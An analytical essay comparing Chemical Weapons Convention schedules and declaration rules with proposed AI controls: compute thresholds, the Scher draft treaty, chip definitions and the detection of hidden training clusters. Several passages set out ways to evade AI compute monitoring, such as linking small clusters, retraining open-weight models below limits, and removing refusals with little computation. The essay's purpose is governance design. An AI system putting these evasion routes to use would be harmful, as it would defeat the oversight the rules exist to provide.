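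The Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines don't fully explain why ricin and saxitoxin are on Schedule 1 and botulinum toxin is not, though it is extremely poisonous and has been part of weapons programmes. Medicine is probably one reason, since Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with little peaceful use and doctors use botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms and wrinkles. Even the looser export controls caused problems for its medical use, and in 2000 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration allowed companies to export certain medical products containing the toxin without a licence.

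Saxitoxin also has peaceful uses. Certain algae produce it, and shellfish that feed on them accumulate it. People who eat the shellfish can develop paralytic shellfish poisoning, so food safety laboratories test catches before sale. To calibrate the tests, a laboratory needs a sample containing a known amount of saxitoxin, which it may have to import. The toxin is also used in diagnostic medicine, according to the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014).

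After the CWC came into force in April 1997, sending one of these samples abroad fell under the same rules as shipping sarin, another Schedule 1 chemical. The two governments had to give 30 days' notice, and a laboratory that had imported a sample could not send part of it to a colleague in a third country. In a 1998 note, the OPCW reported that the rules had affected how quickly shellfish-testing programmes could get new supplies. Scientists warned that further delay would endanger public health. The amounts were far below a single lethal dose and posed no risk to the treaty's purpose.

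Waiting for a better test was not a solution. A newer technique might eventually have reduced the need for saxitoxin, but would not have eliminated it. Laboratories can take several years to validate a method that regulators will accept, and the validation would also have required saxitoxin shipments.

So the parties changed the Verification Annex. A new paragraph, 5bis, exempts transfers of 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less for "medical/diagnostic purposes" from the 30-day wait. The governments still notify the OPCW, but they may do so at the time of the shipment. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the treaty did.

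Countries then had to change their own laws to match. Finland was the first to tell the OPCW it had done so, with a new law timed to take effect on the same day as the treaty change, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). Several other states were still working on theirs that January. The United States still requires importers to give the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security three days' notice of these small amounts of saxitoxin, compared with 45 days for other Schedule 1 chemicals. Britain went further and exempts saxitoxin for shellfish testing from its licensing rules, according to UK government guidance (2025).

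The amendment was narrow. It kept the ban on passing a sample to a third country, and it doesn't mention food, so shellfish testing has to count as "medical/diagnostic" to qualify. The problem arose because the treaty set a minimum quantity for declaring laboratory production, 100 g a year, but none for transfers, so the notice period applied to any amount. The purpose test alone would have allowed these shipments immediately.

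### Agents that are on no schedule

No schedule includes the body's own bioregulators or the fentanyl-type drugs. The one incapacitant listed is BZ, a hallucinogen that the US Army loaded into munitions during the Cold War. BZ is the chemical marked with an asterisk in Schedule 2, so declarations for it start at 1 kg. Its inclusion shows that the drafters listed chemicals armies had already tried.

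A plant that makes fentanyl is therefore covered only by the declaration rules for unscheduled organic chemicals. Those rules start at tens or hundreds of tonnes, far more than is needed of a drug this potent. A large pharmaceutical site may pass the 200-tonne mark because of its other products, but its declaration gives only its main activities, a rough number of plants and a range for total output, without naming the chemicals. The rule also counts only what a site produces "by synthesis", and the text doesn't make clear whether this includes a toxin or bioregulator made by living cells in a tank.

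Adding the drugs to Schedule 1 would be impractical. A country could then hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, including its insulin and fentanyl, and hospitals would face the same problem as the shellfish laboratories on a much larger scale. Schedule 2 would be more workable, but Schedule 2 chemicals may not be transferred to states outside the CWC, so patients there could lose access to medicines.

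In a 2008 debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a contributor named Tucker suggested another approach. States would declare plants that make more than a certain quantity of *peptides*, as a new subcategory of the plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and include many bioregulators. The rule would have covered even peptides that nobody had yet invented.

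Pearson (2008) called the idea "intriguing but inadequate" because most of the incapacitating agents that worry specialists are unlikely to be peptides. An American laboratory report that Tucker himself had cited identified more than two dozen potential agents, most of which were not peptides. Fentanyl is not a peptide either, so the rule would have missed the kind of drug that killed the hostages in Moscow.

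That objection seems right, and it is stronger now. The best-selling drugs for diabetes and obesity are peptides, and companies make them in such large amounts that most of the declarations would come from their factories. The proposal would still have given inspectors some information about bioregulators, which the present rules barely do, but it covered the wrong chemicals to deal with incapacitants.

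Pearson also argued that as chemistry and biology merge, there will be too many possible agents to control one at a time. On this view, verification should test whether a state is obeying the basic prohibition, as well as whether it has any of the listed chemicals, and states should be far more open about what they make and hold. Pearson conceded that this is harder and that the CWC was not designed for it. This approach would also bring back the difficulty of proving purpose, which the lists were meant to ease.

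*Statement by Dr Michael Crowley, University of Bradford* (2022) asked CWC parties to strengthen routine checks on toxins and bioregulators, perhaps by revising the schedules or the rules for unscheduled plants. The most recent change to Schedule 1, in 2020, added Novichok-type nerve agents and other chemicals, but no toxins or bioregulators.

### Forbidden and permitted methods in AI

AI techniques are harder to list than chemicals. A chemical has a structure and usually a registry number, so two chemists can agree on whether a sample is sarin, whereas an AI technique has neither. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI partly through an annex of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods. The final law replaced the annex with a general definition.

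Scher and colleagues also avoid a list when they define AI. They worry that a treaty against machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent another approach that technically fell outside it. Their definition covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They admit that this may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers.

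The draft later uses two opposite kinds of list. Like the CWC, Article VIII, on research, sets a general ban and names categories under it. These include better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Officials of the agreement would sort the restricted work into *prohibited* research, which nobody may do, and *controlled* research, which is allowed under monitoring. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis stays unrestricted, provided it doesn't advance general capabilities.

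Under the AI Technique Whitelist in Article IV, any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods that the Coalition Technical Body has approved. By contrast, an unlisted chemical attracts no special attention under the CWC. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check the training code against the list before the run began, and the agency could approve a set of small changes in advance.

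Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that produces a much more capable model from the same amount of computation. If the treaty only listed forbidden methods, the laboratory could use the new one until governments found out and agreed to add it, so it would have a strong reason to keep the method secret. The CWC is better protected because its general ban also covers chemicals that are not on its schedules. Novichok agents were illegal as weapons long before states added them to the schedules. Article VIII also has a general ban, but somebody must first decide that the new method advances towards superintelligence.

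Under the whitelist, the laboratory could not use the method in a large run until the agency approved it. Nobody would have to prove the method dangerous, and the laboratory would have a reason to disclose it. But harmless improvements would also have to wait. A technique that made models less likely to deceive their users would need approval too, because it is also a training method. The saxitoxin case shows that such delays can be long even when everyone agrees that the item is harmless.

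The whitelist might hardly grow for general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a monitored run as evidence of restricted research, so a developer who asked for approval of a powerful new method might be admitting to a violation. Most additions would then be for narrow applications. That suits drafters who want to halt progress, but a government that wanted only to slow it, or to make it safer, would need to let inventors come forward without penalty.

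The draft doesn't specify how the whitelist should describe its entries, which matters just as much. An entry for "reinforcement learning" (training a model by rewarding good results) would allow almost any new variation, while an entry for an exact algorithm would force developers to seek approval for every adjustment. The CWC's family entries, which have a fixed core and a stated range of variation, are a possible compromise. They work because chemicals with the same core often act on the body in similar ways. Nobody can count on this in AI, where a small change to a training method sometimes makes a large difference.

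The whitelist applies to training, so it would not cover improvements a developer made by building better software around an existing model or finding better ways to prompt it.

### What counts as an AI chip

AI chips look easier to list, since they are physical objects and a few companies make most of them, but Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, including graphics processors and similar products, and adds that hardware built for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it. It leaves the precise definition to an annex.

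The draft AI treaty is meant to avoid needing a list. It limits unmonitored groups of chips to the combined computing power of 16 H100s, counting any chips that the owner could configure to train or run AI. The draft gives examples of groups above the limit, such as three eight-chip H100 servers in one building or any supercomputer, but only as illustrations. A new chip would be covered on the day it went on sale, without anyone having to add it to the treaty.

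The draft's rule on clusters is close to the CWC's treatment of unscheduled chemical plants, since both look at what equipment could do. Both also cover a lot of equipment that is put to harmless uses. Scher and colleagues mention that militaries and intelligence agencies may have data centres above the limit that have nothing to do with AI. However, the CWC's widest category brings occasional visits of a day or less, while the draft requires continuous on-site verification of every cluster above the limit, though the methods may vary with how likely the cluster is to be used for AI.

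Article VI, on manufacturing and trade, also depends on the distinction between AI chips and other advanced chips. The agency must track sales of AI chips even between coalition members, who may trade other advanced chips freely, so someone has to decide which chips are AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible at present, because today's AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, but they present these features as a description of current chips. Their definition also names NPUs, small AI processors that most new phones contain. The annex would have to make clear that selling a phone does not require the agency's approval.

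## Defining by amount of computation

The CWC attaches quantities to its lists of chemicals, such as 1 kg for BZ and 30 tonnes for phosgene. Most AI rules that set a threshold have no list and use only a quantity, the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. Developers whose models exceed the threshold must report, ask permission or stop, while other developers have light duties or none.

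Arms control treaties have used numerical limits for a century. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, and the American-Soviet treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit avoids arguments about wording. But unlike a limit on explosive energy, a fixed limit on computation would allow better models every year.

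### Why regulators count training computation

Computation is easier to count than anything else that goes into a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to count it. One is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of top speed they reached. The other is to calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of that text.

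DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights to process each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. A developer chooses both numbers before training, so a regulator can apply the rule to a model that does not exist yet.

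Large training runs also need hardware that is hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett (2026), who also helped write the Scher draft, says in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Since the biggest runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

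A computation threshold is useful only if computation is related to danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a model's error rate at predicting text falls fairly smoothly as training computation increases, but that its practical abilities improve less predictably. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training computation. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model can do one dangerous thing has to deal with them either way.

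The link between training computation and capability has also weakened, as Erben and colleagues point out. Developers now get large gains by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. They also train models on text that other models wrote, and it isn't obvious which model's total should include the computation used to write it. Published estimates usually include only the final large training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The same model could therefore fall above or below a threshold depending on the counting method.

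### Thresholds in law

The first computation threshold to take effect was in US President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold reflected the concern that a small model trained on dangerous data might be worse than a big one. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

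The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and that it could pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach.

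Providers can rebut this presumption, unlike the one in the Scher draft. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the wording suggests that few will succeed.

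A lower figure helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only indicative. For example, the guidelines do not treat a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

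California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure.

The EU AI Act's compute threshold has not changed, although the industry has. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still gave it as 10²⁵ floating-point operations and noted that Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶. The act lets the Commission update the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

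Ansari's more serious complaint is that the European, American and British approaches all rely on developers to report their own computation. None has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are right or that developers have disclosed every run. The CWC also begins with declarations, but it follows them with inspections.

Some checks are possible now. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it. A regulator could also estimate the total computation from the hardware and compare it with an estimate from the model's size and training data, since a developer who understated one would have to falsify the other to match. Counters inside the chips would be better. Nvidia's H100 has some, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18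 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years before enough chips have it.

### Proposals for a treaty

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concentrate on verification and set no threshold. The other four would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Besides the Scher draft, these four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

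| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Regulates training runs above | Bans hardware above | Regulates hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
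| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

"Regulates" means a licence in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals, and approval or monitoring in the Scher draft.

The numbers differ mainly because the proposals are meant to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt general progress before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, because they think such a system could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. They set their ban low partly to allow for better methods that get more capability from the same computation. Their separate limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications of existing models whose weights anyone can download.

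Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button", the ability to halt large training runs worldwide. It would rely on limits built into chips, licences that chips need to keep running, and registries of who owns which chips.

*A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI head Miotti and others, proposes preventing superintelligence for twenty years while licensed developers keep working below a computation limit. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to "close the gates" to AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas and develop controllable tools instead. Both proposals allow models somewhat larger than today's under supervision, so both start licensing at the EU's figure and set the ban a hundred times higher.

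According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ would therefore end work that the leading companies now do routinely, while a ban at 10²⁷ would at first stop very little, though that could change quickly. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ in about 17 months.

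### What sixteen chips can do

The Scher draft's cap of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities allows about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices. The draft rates one H100 at 989 TFLOP/s, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster performs:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

Dividing each of the draft's thresholds by that speed gives the time the cluster needs to reach it:

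- 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins: about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training: 73 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for training: two years

Chips never run at top speed for long, so Scher and colleagues assume that the cluster runs at half speed. They also assume that it uses shorter, less precise numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, so they reach the same 7.3 days and two years. Their draft counts each operation on these shorter numbers as a full operation, so a developer can't reduce the total by using less precise arithmetic.

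The two years needed to reach the higher threshold would deter most people, but the lower thresholds are weaker. Anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the monitoring threshold in a week, and the treaty would depend on them to report it. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

The post-training limit is more worrying, because someone could download a powerful public model and retrain it past the legal limit in 73 days. Memory would be an obstacle with the largest public models. By Barnett's figures, they take up around 1,000 GB before the extra memory that training requires, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total. Smaller models would fit easily.

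A cheat could also link several clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips, working together perfectly, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. The draft treats chips networked to work together as a single cluster, even in different buildings, so this would be illegal, but someone would still have to detect it. Barnett considers training spread over many small sites one of the main ways around a threshold. Possible responses include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

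### Drift

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the computation needed to get the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *n* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce about what a run of 10²⁴ × *g*ⁿ FLOP would produce today. A threshold fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow much stronger models over time.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, from a study published in 2024. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The highest prominent estimate is about 60, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI is the institute behind the Scher draft, so it has a stake in the answer. But its method suits the question. A developer hiding under a threshold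 would be using less computation to match a level of capability that someone had already reached, and MIRI's method tracks how little computation that takes.

After two years, a run at the Scher draft's limit would be equivalent to a run today of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP if *g* is 3, 10²⁶ FLOP if *g* is 10, or 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if *g* is 60. The second figure is roughly the size of the biggest runs now, and the third is above the threshold of every ban in the table.

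None of these estimates is reliable. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, so the trend lines are based on a handful of models, and a developer can tune a model to do well on the tests that define "the same level". Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The estimates also mostly leave out gains from post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

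The price of using AI is a separate matter from the computation needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. This is the price customers pay, and it falls partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete. Excluding those effects, the paper estimates that better algorithms alone account for a factor of about three each year. By that estimate, applying the price trend to a training threshold would overstate the drift.

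The cause of algorithmic progress matters to a treaty drafter as much as its speed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain comes from using more computation, because some inventions help mainly at large scale. In one of its comparisons, which Ho describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for far larger models, progress would weaken thresholds less than the headline figures suggest. Small runs would benefit least from new methods, and a cap on training would slow the progress that erodes it. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the Scher limit.

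Better data may work the other way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public training data and trained the combinations at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 in six years, or less than 2 a year, which is slow compared with the other estimates. But Patel and Han think that clean data helps small models most, and a threshold leaves small models unregulated. Filtering text is also harder to police than building a data centre.

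The latest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published in November on how well its models predict text after their first round of training. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures are arranged by release date, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency is a very large part of the general speed-up in AI research. If so, estimates based on older models are too low.

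Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes basing shared safety limits on a model's prediction error. This measure would at least reflect better methods, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

Barnett describes two ways that drift undermines a fixed threshold. Developers in monitored data centres can eventually build a dangerous model within the legal limit, so governments have to lower it. Developers can also eventually build one on a cluster too small to be monitored, so governments have to look for smaller clusters. Barnett thinks this kind of regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough.

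Scher and colleagues would restrict research largely for this reason. They also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a treaty body would have had little warning of it.

### Finding small facilities

Lowering the threshold only helps if inspectors can find the additional facilities it covers. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcement into monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking new chips as they leave the factory, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls. Inspectors monitor known chips one by one, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible. New chips come from so few factories that governments could halt production if they had to.

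The main signs of a hidden facility are its cooling equipment and power use, and a smaller facility has less of both. The times in the table are based on the same 989 TFLOP/s per chip as before.

| H100s in the facility | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
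| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units; it all fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Satellites can generally find a 10,000-chip facility, which draws about 10 megawatts, but they are much less likely to find smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much in finding the smallest sites, because millions of mid-sized commercial customers each use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

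A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is fairly easy to police at present because breaking it within a year or so would take a facility visible from space. A ban at 10²⁴ would be harder to police because hardware that fits in a shipping container could break it in four months. Even the looser proposals have this problem at their lower thresholds. Miotti and colleagues would license hardware from about 100 H100s and Aguirre from about 1,000, and satellites would miss installations of either size.

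The 10,000-chip figure is uncertain, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It rests on one analysis of satellite images by an outside researcher, whose software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is for data centres that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

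Records can help inspectors account for existing chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If a treaty also tracked every new chip, inspectors would have to search for these missing chips only once, at the start.

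### The case for a crude filter

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts most of these criticisms but still defends thresholds as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Such a filter must be easy to apply, catch most of the models worth examining and exclude nearly all the others, but it doesn't have to track risk exactly. If it catches a harmless model, the developer only has to fill in some forms and run some tests.

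The CWC's 200-tonne rule for unscheduled organic chemicals is a filter of this sort. Inspectors use it to decide which plants to visit, not to judge whether a chemical, such as a paint ingredient, is a weapon.

This is a good defence of the EU's and California's thresholds, because exceeding them leads to paperwork and testing. It is a much weaker defence of the Scher draft's ban, which makes a harmless model above the threshold illegal unless the agency grants an exception. Only someone who shares the drafters' view of the danger would accept such a ban.

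The defence also does not help with dangerous models that fall below the line. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a computation threshold, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A filter needs another way to catch such models. In the EU, for example, the Commission can classify smaller models as posing systemic risk.

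Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, without trying to track a fixed level of ability. Because companies keep training larger models, a threshold meant to catch only the leaders has to rise, by a factor of about five each year on current trends. A threshold meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach has to fall, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year on Barnett's range. If a treaty used a single number for both purposes, its members would disagree about whether to raise or lower it at every change.

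## What counts as one model and as making it

A limit on training computation works only if everyone agrees which computation counts as training and which model it belongs to. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention left a similar question open in the rules for ordinary chemical plants, and members still disagreed about it twenty years after the treaty came into force.

### The dispute over "produced by synthesis"

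The CWC's 200-tonne declaration rule for unscheduled organic chemicals counts only what a site "produced by synthesis". Reacting two compounds in a heated steel tank is plainly synthesis, but it is less clear whether the term covers yeast turning sugar into alcohol, or an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a particular reaction) converting one compound into another. According to the OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), by a working group of its scientific advisers, the negotiators of the late 1980s concentrated on the processes that armies had used to make nerve and blister agents. Companies were already making a substantial number of chemicals biologically.

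In December 1997, a few months after the treaty came into force, the parties decided that "production" of scheduled chemicals includes biological processes, so making saxitoxin with microbes counts just as making it from chemical ingredients does. A year later they referred the same question about unscheduled chemicals to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board.

In 2012 the board endorsed the working group's view that the term should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". Industry was moving towards biological methods, and the group cited an estimate that they would account for about 10% of chemical production by 2020. Its members doubted that anyone would use these methods to make chemical agents on a large scale, because scaling up a new biological process takes a lot of money and time. They were more concerned about toxins that kill in microgram doses, since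 a weapon needs so little. They also recognised that their reading would cover breweries, and suggested that exemptions for plants making alcoholic drinks or biofuels might be justified.

The OPCW then used the questionnaire in its *Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2016) to ask members how many more sites they would have to declare under the board's reading. The OPCW's *Results of the Survey on Biomediated Processes* (2017) records 32 replies. Twelve countries already declared plants whatever process they used, though four of them made exceptions, for example for alcoholic drinks. Seventeen did not, and three gave no answer. Without exemptions, that reading would have added 2,904 sites that make food and drink. With exemptions for food, drink and biofuels, it would have added about 60 sites in all.

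The true numbers must be higher, because most OPCW members did not reply and nine of those that did could not give a precise figure. Even so, the survey suggests nearly all the burden of the broad reading comes from breweries and similar plants. Many of these make a single product. The OPCW considers plants that make different chemicals in batches more relevant to the treaty, because their owners can convert them more easily.

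Exemptions need definitions too, and countries disagreed about those. In October 2016, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board noted that some definitions of a biological process included fermentation but not fermentation with an enzyme catalyst, although both depend on enzymes (*Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Fourth Session*, 2016). Some countries also included chemicals from natural sources, and the board doubted that anyone could define "natural" when the source might be a genetically modified crop. One country in the survey left out proteins but included peptides of a fixed length.

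The board repeated its advice in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018). OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) recommends only that the organisation keep investigating how synthetic biology may affect verification. The parties do not appear to have settled the matter since. The American regulations from BIS seem to count biological production for scheduled chemicals but still use "produced by synthesis" for the others. A company that makes a peptide with microbes may therefore have to declare its factory in one country but not in another, even though it would have to declare a factory that made the same peptide chemically in both.

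The dispute affects only what countries declare. Both treaties ban poisons however they are made (the BWC says "whatever their origin or method of production"), so neither ban depends on the meaning of "synthesis". Wording this broad causes no problem in a ban, because the ban exempts permitted purposes such as brewing beer. A declaration rule has no such exemption, so a drafter who used the same wording in one would need another way to exclude breweries.

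### Training in the Scher draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run broadly, as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights). *Pre-training* is the run in which a model first learns general patterns from a very large amount of data, before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Any later run is *post-training*, as is all training of an AI that existed before the agreement took effect.

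A laboratory could not escape this definition by inventing a new way to adjust the weights, just as growing a toxin in yeast does not put it outside the BWC. The definition excludes prompting, which means giving a model better instructions, and connecting a model to a search engine, because neither changes the weights. If the definition included them, every customer who learned to phrase a question well would count as training a model.

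The draft's limit for post-training is a tenth of its general limit, so companies would care a great deal which one applied. A company that wants to improve on a strong model it owns may use 10²³ FLOP if it continues to train the old weights. If it starts from random weights and trains them on text generated by the old model, this counts as pre-training a new model, and the company may use ten times as much if the treaty's agency approves. Much of the new model's ability may still come from the old one. If a company had paused halfway through its first training run on the day the agreement took effect, the other half might count as post-training.

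Some techniques, such as merging two models by combining their weights, don't fit the definition well. Merging takes very little arithmetic, and lawyers could argue about whether it "optimises" anything. Erben and colleagues discuss it among the techniques that make it hard to say how much computation a model took. Their general answer is to count all computation that directly contributes to changing the weights of the released model, unless a specific exclusion applies. They also warn that companies now update models so often that outsiders have trouble telling a new model from a new version of an old one.

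### When a modifier becomes a maker

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and train it further. A law that places duties on a model's maker must therefore define when someone who modifies the model also counts as a maker.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run belongs to the same model, so updates do not create new ones. An outsider who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the outsider cannot find out the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original poses a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model.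 For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the changes.

One third of the original computation is a sensible measure of who did the work but a poorer measure of risk. For DeepSeek-V3, it is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses a systemic risk. So the more powerful the original model, the more an outsider may modify it before taking on a provider's duties.

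The fixed limit in the Scher draft has the opposite effect. Its 10²³ FLOP is about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and 0.1% of the larger model's. This suits a treaty whose drafters worry most about the strongest models. But the limit is a ban, while the EU's fraction only determines who has to do the paperwork.

Someone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would fall below both numbers, because that takes very little computation. The collection that includes the study by Erben and colleagues also contains a proposal to classify a modified model as new according to how its behaviour has changed. Such a test could detect the missing refusals, but someone would have to run it on a great many modified models, most of them harmless, and a developer could not know the result before training.

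### Distillation

A company that distils a model sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The first model is called the *teacher* and the second the *student*. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A company can also distil a competitor's model, because it needs access only to the answers, not the weights.

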